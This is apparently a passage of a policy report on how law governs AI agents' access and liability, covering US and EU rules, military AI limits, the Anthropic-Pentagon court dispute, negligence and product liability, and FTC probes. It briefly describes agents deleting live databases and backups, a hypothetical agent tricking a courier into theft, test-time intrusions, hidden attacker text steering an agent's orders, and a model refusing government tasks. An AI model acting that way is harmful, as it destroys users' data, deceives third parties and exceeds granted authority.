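The United States has no single law like NIS2. Mandatory standards for the power grid require operators to authorise electronic access according to need. Federal directives for major pipelines require operators to apply least privilege and report incidents within 24 hours. Water systems have much weaker rules, because in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency dropped its attempt to add cybersecurity to their inspections.

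In 2022, Congress ordered a general rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for completing it. Companies don't have to report under that law until the final rule takes effect. The United States also has no federal counterpart to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, although makers of connected medical devices must show the FDA how they will handle security flaws.

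In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies advised operators of industrial equipment not to let language models make safety decisions, but an operator can ignore this advice without breaking a federal rule.

### Licensed firms and everyone else

Sector regulators can inspect a firm before anything has gone wrong, and many can restrict or withdraw its permission to operate. This gives them more influence over an agent's permissions than an AI regulator has under a law that relies on providers to assess themselves. Because they also know what the agent is supposed to do, they can be more specific than a general AI law, which has to use words such as "appropriate". FINRA, for example, can name trading and payment systems as ones an agent should not access. Sector regulators can do all this without a legal definition of an AI agent.

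Sector rules leave coverage uneven. A retailer, a recruitment agency or a property manager may give an agent the same access as a bank does, without a regulator that inspects its systems. Small organisations often fall below the rules' size thresholds, and most model developers hold no licence in the sectors where customers use their models. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). The commission can sue companies in most industries, but it doesn't routinely examine their systems as a bank examiner would.

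Sector rules protect people least when they use their own AI agents. Ana's bank has to protect her account from thieves, and her hospital has to restrict its staff's access to her records. Once she gives her agent both logins, neither institution has to check whether the agent needs them.

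## Limits on AI inside governments and armed forces

People can choose whether to give an AI agent their bank login, but they have no say in whether the tax office gives an agent their tax return. Governments hold records that people were required to provide, and someone who dislikes a government's decision can't go to a competitor. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share those records. Most American rules on government use of AI are instructions from the White House or the Defense Department, which the executive branch can change without Congress's approval.

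### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act covers records that a federal agency looks up by a person's name or number. The agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. The two exceptions that matter most for AI agents allow disclosure to employees who need the record for their duties and disclosure for a "routine use". A routine use must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, and the agency must announce it beforehand.

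Suppose a benefits office lets an agent answer questions about claims. The first exception covers "officers and employees", and software is neither. The office would probably argue that the employee running the agent is the one who sees the record. On that reading, the agent should open only the files that employee needs. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the record also leaves the agency, so the office probably needs a routine use or a contract that applies the act's rules to the developer.

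The act also restricts computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to check, for example, whether people who claim benefits have undeclared wages. The agencies need a written agreement, and before they cut anyone's payments, they must normally verify the result independently and give the person a chance to contest it. An AI agent that finds a mismatch therefore cannot lawfully cut the payments by itself.

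Enforcement is weaker. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and anyone suing for damages over a disclosure must prove that the violation was intentional or wilful and caused actual harm. Courts can also be slow to settle who "needs" a record. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued, although a lower court had found that the team probably did not need them.

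### White House memoranda for civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. In its main memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), OMB tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, under which AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This would normally cover an agent that recommends refusing a disability claim, but not one that books the hearing room.

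For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, and assess its likely impact, including on privacy
- monitor its effects while it is in use
- train staff and make sure that people can intervene
- offer a remedy or an appeal to people affected by its decisions
- stop using the system if it doesn't meet these requirements

The first item comes from a summary by the consultancy ML Strategies, and most of the others come from Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Whether the items apply depends on what the AI helps to decide, so an agent that can open every file in the department but only drafts internal summaries may need none of them.

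An agency's own Chief AI Officer may also waive a safeguard on the ground that it would increase the overall risk or get in the way of critical work. The agency must publish its waivers with a justification, along with a yearly inventory of its AI uses. OMB receives reports, and inspectors general and congressional auditors can investigate, but no outside body approves a waiver in advance. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an applicant cannot sue an agency merely for skipping the tests. A lawsuit would have to rely on the Privacy Act, the constitutional right to due process or general administrative law.

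Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends largely on how agencies read "principal basis". In August 2026 the US government's personnel office said that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists recruitment as high-risk. The American reading is defensible only if managers weigh each application themselves instead of following the AI's ranking.

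Gaps in record-keeping make this hard to check afterwards. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Material may become a record if, for instance, the agency relies on it in a decision, but agencies can destroy some of these records as soon as they have served their purpose. If an AI agent reads fifty files and writes a summary that cites three, an auditor may find only the summary.

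Two more memoranda concern purchasing. M-25-22 sets risk-management duties for AI contracts and favours American products, according to the OECD's entry on the *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). It also recommends contract terms that stop suppliers from training their commercial products on government data without permission. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. This second memorandum covers what a model writes and does not limit which records it can open. It lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

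Congress required OMB to issue guidance on AI but left most of the content to the White House. OMB's 2025 memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and the next president could replace it just as easily.

### Public bodies in Europe

European governments face more statutory limits. From December 2027, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most systems on the AI Act's high-risk list, such as one that decides on benefit claims. From then, it also may not use one that is missing from the EU's database. Police and border systems go in a section of the database that the public cannot see. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine its public bodies for violations.

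Some prohibitions already apply. Police may not use AI that relies solely on profiling to predict that a person will commit a crime. They also may not scan faces in public places in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person.

The AI Act exempts systems with only military, defence or national security purposes, even when the user is a private contractor working for an army. If the police borrow an army's surveillance system for an ordinary investigation, the act applies to that use. The GDPR also excludes national security. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to exempt systems, but they contain no rules on testing, logging or permissions.

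The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. Each country chooses how to deal with the rest of the private sector. The treaty excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

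The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, but signing alone does not oblige them to carry it out. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and none had ratified it by autumn 2025. Even in force, it would rely on governments reporting to each other, because it creates no court and imposes no fines.

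### Human control of weapons

Congress legislated on AI and nuclear weapons in the 2025 edition of its annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy. Section 1638 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A president cannot repeal this section, but it is a statement of policy, with no penalty and no procedure for checking compliance. It also focuses on how the military carries out a decision, so it is less clear that it would limit an AI system that helped the president decide, for example by analysing signs of an attack.

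No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main limit is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon select and engage targets itself.

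A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive is binding on the armed forces, but the department's leaders can rewrite it.

Congress has mainly imposed reporting requirements. The 2024 act requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. The 2026 act goes further by barring AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from the department's systems and ordering a policy on securing AI against threats such as tampering.

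| Measure | Legal force | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | Binding statute; people can sue | Congress |
| OMB memoranda | Bind civilian agencies; no rights for the public | The White House |
| Section 1638 on nuclear weapons | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Congress |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Binds the armed forces internally | The Defense Department |
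| Duties to report to Congress on autonomous weapons | Binding statute | Congress |
| Exclusion of DeepSeek from defence systems | Binding statute | Congress |

OMB's safeguards do not cover AI in national security systems, which have their own policies. In June 2026 a presidential memo pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect the most capable models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

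### Anthropic's two limits

Where no statute restricts a government's use of AI, a supplier can try to set limits by contract. Anthropic did so when it supplied Claude to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Its terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. Trump then banned its products in federal agencies, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. In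 early March the department issued two supply-chain risk designations, each under a different statute.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". It did not claim a right to keep the contract, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

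The department held that the law should determine what the military may do, and that no company should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the department, stresses that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

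### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because the 2018 supply-chain act sends disputes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

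| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the department had installed it | Yes, through the training of each new version |
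| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside; the wider bans blocked | Designation stands |

The difference in wording between the two statutes explains part of the split. The D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, and told Anthropic that the question was what the company does, regardless of its reasons. The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny.

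The judges also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit said that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic trains restrictions into them. Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. In the case Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

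Lin's account is more convincing on sabotage, because a company that plans to secretly cripple a model does not usually publish the limits it wants and offer to help its customer leave. The D.C. Circuit has the stronger argument about planning, since a commander needs to know beforehand what the software will not do. But that concern is a better reason to buy a different model than to impose a national security designation, which also keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the department. The majority accepted this "clean break" because examining each contractor's uses would have taken time and money.

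All developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could cover any developer. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the act covered deceptive interference, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA similarly complains about uncertainty for contractors.

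Both cases may continue. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

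### Can a supplier's terms limit a government?

A supplier can refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, but it cannot make the government accept its own. The government can avoid a limit that one company insists on by buying from another that doesn't. Lin ruled for Anthropic but wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

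Anthropic's terms were also hard to enforce while they lasted. Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model. The department held the model, chose its data and tools, and set its permissions. If an official had used Claude to compile profiles of thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist.

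"All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it may sound. The Constitution and surveillance statutes restrict wiretaps and searches, but agencies can buy much personal data from commercial brokers, and an AI agent could combine it far faster than analysts can. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians but does not require a person to choose each target. The more specific American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department can rewrite. Only Congress could make Anthropic's two limits binding on the department whichever model it buys.

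## Liability for what an AI agent does

Companies make most decisions about an agent's powers without direct involvement from Congress or the courts. They weigh what they would save by giving an agent wider access against what they might have to pay if something goes wrong, and liability law determines much of that potential cost.

Suppose a small IT firm in California manages an online retailer's customer database. The firm is deciding whether to give its AI agent full administrator rights, which would let the agent do anything to the database, or to have an employee approve every deletion. The figures below are invented, as is the $1.5 million that losing the database would cost the retailer.

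| | Full administrator rights | Employee approves deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's yearly saving | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Yearly chance that the agent destroys the database | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm per year | $30,000 | $1,500 |
| Firm's net gain if it pays for all harm | −$10,000 | $13,500 |
| Firm's net gain if a contract caps its liability at $200,000 | $16,000 | $14,800 |

A firm that has to pay for all the harm will keep the approval step. With the cap, a firm is better off giving the agent full rights, because the retailer bears most of the risk. Liability also does little to restrain a firm that could not afford the damages or expects its victims never to find out who harmed them.

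### When an agent's order binds its user

American law accepted contracts made by software long before today's agents. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies to "electronic agents", programs that act at least partly without a person reviewing each action. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

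State law covers attribution in more detail. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows two programs to form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. Under the official comments from 1999, such programs are tools, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. If a company's AI purchasing agent orders 1,000 office chairs instead of ten, the company is therefore probably bound by the order.

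Under the ordinary law of mistake, a company may escape an order its AI agent placed in error if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the order was wrong. That argument is strong if a company with 12 employees orders 1,000 chairs, but weak if it orders 20. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives individuals an extra right to cancel if they make an error while dealing with a company's software and the software offers no chance to correct it. A company whose own agent made the error has no such right. The law is unsettled on whether an order counts as the company's act if text hidden by an attacker caused the agent to place it.

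Companies can limit this risk by telling suppliers in advance that any order above, say, $5,000 needs an employee's signature. A supplier that ignores the notice can hardly claim that it reasonably relied on the agent's order.

### Why software is not a legal agent

The word "agent" has a narrower meaning in law. The standard American summary of agency law, which Desai and Riedl quote, describes a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal agrees to let the agent act on its behalf, under its control, and in ways that can affect its legal position. Software is not a person, so it cannot consent to this relationship, owe anyone loyalty or pay damages.

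This matters most when an agent harms an outsider. If an employee of the IT firm carelessly deleted the database, the firm would be vicariously liable for the employee's negligence, even if it had trained and supervised the employee perfectly. If an AI agent deletes the database, no employee may have been negligent, so the retailer has to show that the firm itself was at fault. A firm could in theory reduce its liability by replacing a careful employee with software.

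Baker McKenzie nevertheless expects agency principles to lead courts to hold the company behind the AI liable. This seems likely, but a court would have to reason by analogy. Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people who use AI agents responsible and judging the agents' behaviour by objective standards, since the agents have no intentions of their own.

Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, rather than apply it directly to software. They find that computer science has largely neglected one of these problems, the duty of loyalty. For example, a shopping agent that favours its developer's business partners may follow every instruction and still serve its user badly. They want developers to train models to avoid such conflicts of interest. That could prevent some harm, but a training goal gives users no legal claim when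 the training fails.

### Negligence and foreseeability

To win a negligence case, a victim must usually prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. American courts sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

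*B < P × L*

For the IT firm, the approval step costs $5,000 a year in lost savings and reduces the expected harm by $28,500, so leaving it out would be negligent under the formula. Real firms rarely know the probabilities, particularly for a new agent, so courts also look at industry practice and official advice.

A court may consider foreseeability at three stages: duty (whether the defendant could foresee harm to people like the victim), breach (whether the risk was foreseeable enough to require precautions), and proximate cause (whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless). Usually only the general type of harm must be foreseeable. The IT firm could not excuse itself by showing that nobody had predicted exactly how its agent would delete the database, because agents have deleted working databases before. The Australian who asked for a place in a fitness class could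 argue much more plausibly that he did not foresee a break-in.

The economic loss rule may also bar a negligence claim in the database case. Under this rule, American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for financial losses, such as lost sales, unless the victim also suffered injury or property damage. Courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as property.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

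California's AB 316, codified as Civil Code section 1714.46, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI acted autonomously. It rules out only that defense, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. A non-profit has invoked the ban against OpenAI.

The California law is narrow partly because the defense it bars had not worked before. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), found no example of a defendant using it successfully and described one attempt, from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt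 about C$812.

The final statute expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Business groups had feared that the bill would stop them from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The rule is fair to defendants, but it lets them make much the same excuse in different words. Although the IT firm may not tell a jury that the agent acted on its own, it may say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The retailer must still prove every element of its claim.

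AB 316 is more useful when several companies are involved, because each can assign part of the blame to the others but not to the software.

### Product liability

For at least some kinds of defect, product liability does not require a victim to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In the United States this is mostly state law that developed around physical goods, and courts are divided on whether it covers software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Product liability generally covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so the economic loss rule is an obstacle for victims who lose only money, as it is in negligence.

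The EU has settled the question about software. European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lists software as a product. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. (A correction in May 2026 moved the start forward by a day.)

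Suppose a student in Munich lets a newly released desktop assistant tidy her laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. She has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

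The directive helps her with the evidence:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

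The developer can rebut these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states can remove this defence. Developers of opaque models will presumably use this defence often. A developer that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, and it is liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. Terms of service cannot exclude this liability. If the fault lay in the model, the student can also claim against the model's maker as the manufacturer of a defective component.

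The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data, but not money that an agent wastes. It protects individuals, not companies. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, so it covers damage to a laptop used for both home and work, but not the loss of the work files on it.

Member states have to write the directive into national law. Germany's version takes effect on 9 December and lets consumers claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late, and as of 4 December its government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria passes a law, people there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

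### Who pays for a deleted database

Now suppose the Californian IT firm grants its agent full administrator rights. An employee asks the agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes the retailer's live database and the backups, which the same account controls. The retailer spends $400,000 rebuilding its records and loses $1.1 million in sales.

| Defendant | What the retailer must prove | Main obstacles |
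|---|---|---|
| The IT firm, which used the agent | The firm promised competent service, broke that promise and so caused the loss | The cap in the contract |
| The agent's seller | Careless or defective design, such as default settings that allow deletion without confirmation, caused the loss | No contract with the retailer; the economic loss rule; the firm chose the permissions |
| The model maker | The model itself was defective, or its maker was careless, and this caused the loss | The same, and the seller's tools and the firm's instructions also shaped the result |

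The retailer's contract claim against the IT firm is the easiest to prove. The retailer need not explain why the model generated the command to delete the database, because a competent contractor would not have let one instruction destroy both the data and the backups.

The retailer would need the agent's logs and default settings to make its case against the seller, and perhaps evidence that competing products ask before deleting. The model maker is the hardest to hold liable. A model can respond differently to the same request, so a later test may not reproduce the deletion. American law also generally protects the supplier of a sound component from liability for a product that someone else designed badly. The model maker would point out that it didn't build the deletion tool or grant access to the database.

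Contracts then determine who bears the loss. Suppose the IT firm's contract with the retailer caps the firm's liability at $200,000, and the seller's terms cap its liability to the firm at one year's fees, or $6,000. If the retailer's other claims fail and both caps hold, the retailer bears $1.3 million, the IT firm $194,000, the seller $6,000 and the model maker nothing. Without the $200,000 cap, the IT firm would bear $1,494,000, which might bankrupt it. In either case the seller pays only $6,000, although it could make every customer's agent ask before deleting.

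Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a liability cap if the defendant was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately. Giving an untested agent control of the only backups might count as gross negligence, but the retailer can't rely on a court agreeing. It would do better to negotiate contract terms beforehand, such as human approval for deletions, backups that the agent cannot reach, and insurance large enough to cover the loss. The first two terms limit the agent's access, and the retailer can enforce them before anything goes wrong.

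A retailer in the EU would also have to rely on contract law and ordinary national liability law, because the Product Liability Directive does not compensate companies or cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

### The withdrawn EU proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a provider's or user's fault had caused the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it expected no agreement among governments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that Poland had been willing to continue work on the proposal during its Council presidency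 that year.

Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal would have helped companies as well as people, but it probably would not have helped the retailer much. The power to order disclosure covered only high-risk systems, and a database agent normally isn't one. The victim also still had to prove fault before the presumption applied.

The summer's intrusions revived the debate over liability, and members of the European Parliament argued about it on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had already said that the Act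 was sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the Act does not meet the demand for liability, because it lets regulators fine a company without giving victims a right to compensation.

### Can existing doctrine adapt?

Desai and Riedl think today's law can handle AI agents if engineers keep improving interfaces, training and explanations of what an agent did. Existing legal concepts are flexible enough for courts to raise the standard of reasonable care as incidents become known, and to treat a careless grant of permissions as the user's own fault. The Air Canada case was decided without new doctrine.

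*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article on injuries caused by autonomous agents, questions whether the usual foreseeability test is fair. It argues that advanced AI is not unpredictable by nature. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability, so the article argues that they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. It proposes relaxing foreseeability at the duty stage, where judges would apply clear categories that favour victims. Courts would still examine foreseeability in detail when deciding breach and proximate cause, so developers would not be liable for every injury.

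This change is sensible for a patient whom an AI agent injures in a way nobody had seen before, but it covers only personal injury. The retailer's main problems are finding evidence, getting past the economic loss rule, and finding a defendant with enough money, rather than foreseeability.

Strict liability would go further by making a defendant pay regardless of how careful it was. American law already applies it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Victims would not have to argue about what a developer should have foreseen, and developers would have to consider whether to run a risky test at all, as well as how carefully to run it. The main objection is that a company can be made to pay for choices it did not make. For example, a model developer has little control over whether a customer gives an agent access to its only backups. High liability could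 also keep smaller developers out of the market.

The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for a developer's own tests, like those behind the July intrusions. The developer chooses the model, the safeguards and the network connection, while the outsiders it harms never agreed to take part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. There is also a good case for holding a business liable for an AI agent's actions when it would be liable for the same carelessness by an employee, since victims should not be worse off because a company chose software. For defects in products that reach consumers, the EU's new directive already comes close to strict liability.

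### When nobody intended the crime

Most serious crimes, including hacking, require a guilty state of mind. An agent carrying out a lawful task may therefore do something that would be a crime if a person did it with that state of mind, without anyone being guilty of it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines AI agents that hire people. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents pay people for physical errands. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to recover a tenant's overdue rent, and the agent hires a courier to collect "the landlord's bicycle", which really belongs to the tenant. The courier believes the bicycle is the landlord's, and the landlord doesn't know about the errand, so neither intended to steal. Under the innocent agent principle, a person who tricks someone else into committing a crime is guilty of it, but here the trick came from software, which the law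 cannot punish. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

To close the gap, he would hold users and the people agents hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Anyone who knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards would commit an intent-based offence, and developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. He rejects punishing the AI itself as impractical.

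Criminal law covers some unintended harm, but not all of it. Many legal systems already punish recklessness, and a death caused by gross negligence can be manslaughter. An engineer who leaves an agent in control of a chemical plant after repeated warnings could be guilty without wanting anyone to die. Convicting a courier who was deceived and had no control over the agent would be harsh. Civil liability suits most unintended harm better, because it compensates the victim without convicting anyone of a crime.

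### The Federal Trade Commission as a backstop

Private lawsuits work badly when an agent costs each of a million users $20, because few people would sue over that amount and many terms of service prohibit class actions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on the public's behalf under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. Advertising that an agent cannot spend money without approval would be deceptive if it can. To show that a practice is unfair, the commission must prove, among other things, that its benefits do not outweigh the injury to consumers.

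The commission does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. It can seek an order that requires safeguards or outside audits for years, and a company that breaks such an order faces heavy fines. The threat is less immediate than the maximum penalties suggest, because the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to obtain refunds.

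In summer 2026 the FTC began investigating AI companies, and a spokesperson later confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It sent the subpoenas on 14 October. In them it requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and each ran to more than 50 pages (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

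The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but that the commission did not name them. Anthropic, which was presenting its planned share offering to investors that day, said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

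The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence, and they are not accusations that a company broke the law. The request for marketing documents suggests one likely theory, that the companies promised more safety than they delivered. A deception case would be fairly straightforward if the FTC found a specific false promise. The intrusions themselves would be harder to treat as deception, because they happened during tests and the affected organisations had not relied on any advertisement. The FTC would probably have to argue instead that inadequate safeguards were unfair, and show how they injured consumers.

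## Voluntary frameworks, technical standards and company commitments

Most practical advice on how to set up an AI agent's access comes from standards bodies and security agencies rather than statutes, and a company can usually ignore it without breaking the law. AI developers have also published their own safety policies, which they can rewrite.

### General frameworks for managing AI

The US standards agency NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a general method for finding and reducing risks, with four functions. An organisation decides who is responsible for its AI systems ("govern"), describes what each system is for and whom it could harm ("map"), tests it ("measure") and deals with the problems it finds ("manage"). Managing a system includes being able to override it or switch it off. The framework has no specific rules on permissions, but a 2024 supplement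 on generative AI supports giving a system only the tools its task requires, according to *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of rules for agents.

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the framework suits agents poorly because it relies heavily on testing. In their view, testing compares a fixed output with a known baseline, whereas an agent works out a new series of steps each time. They are right that no test can cover every series, but testers can run an agent through whole tasks, and the framework also covers monitoring during use. Their more useful point is that the danger depends less on how advanced a model is than on what it can reach, so they want rules to focus on tools, permissions and the software around the model.

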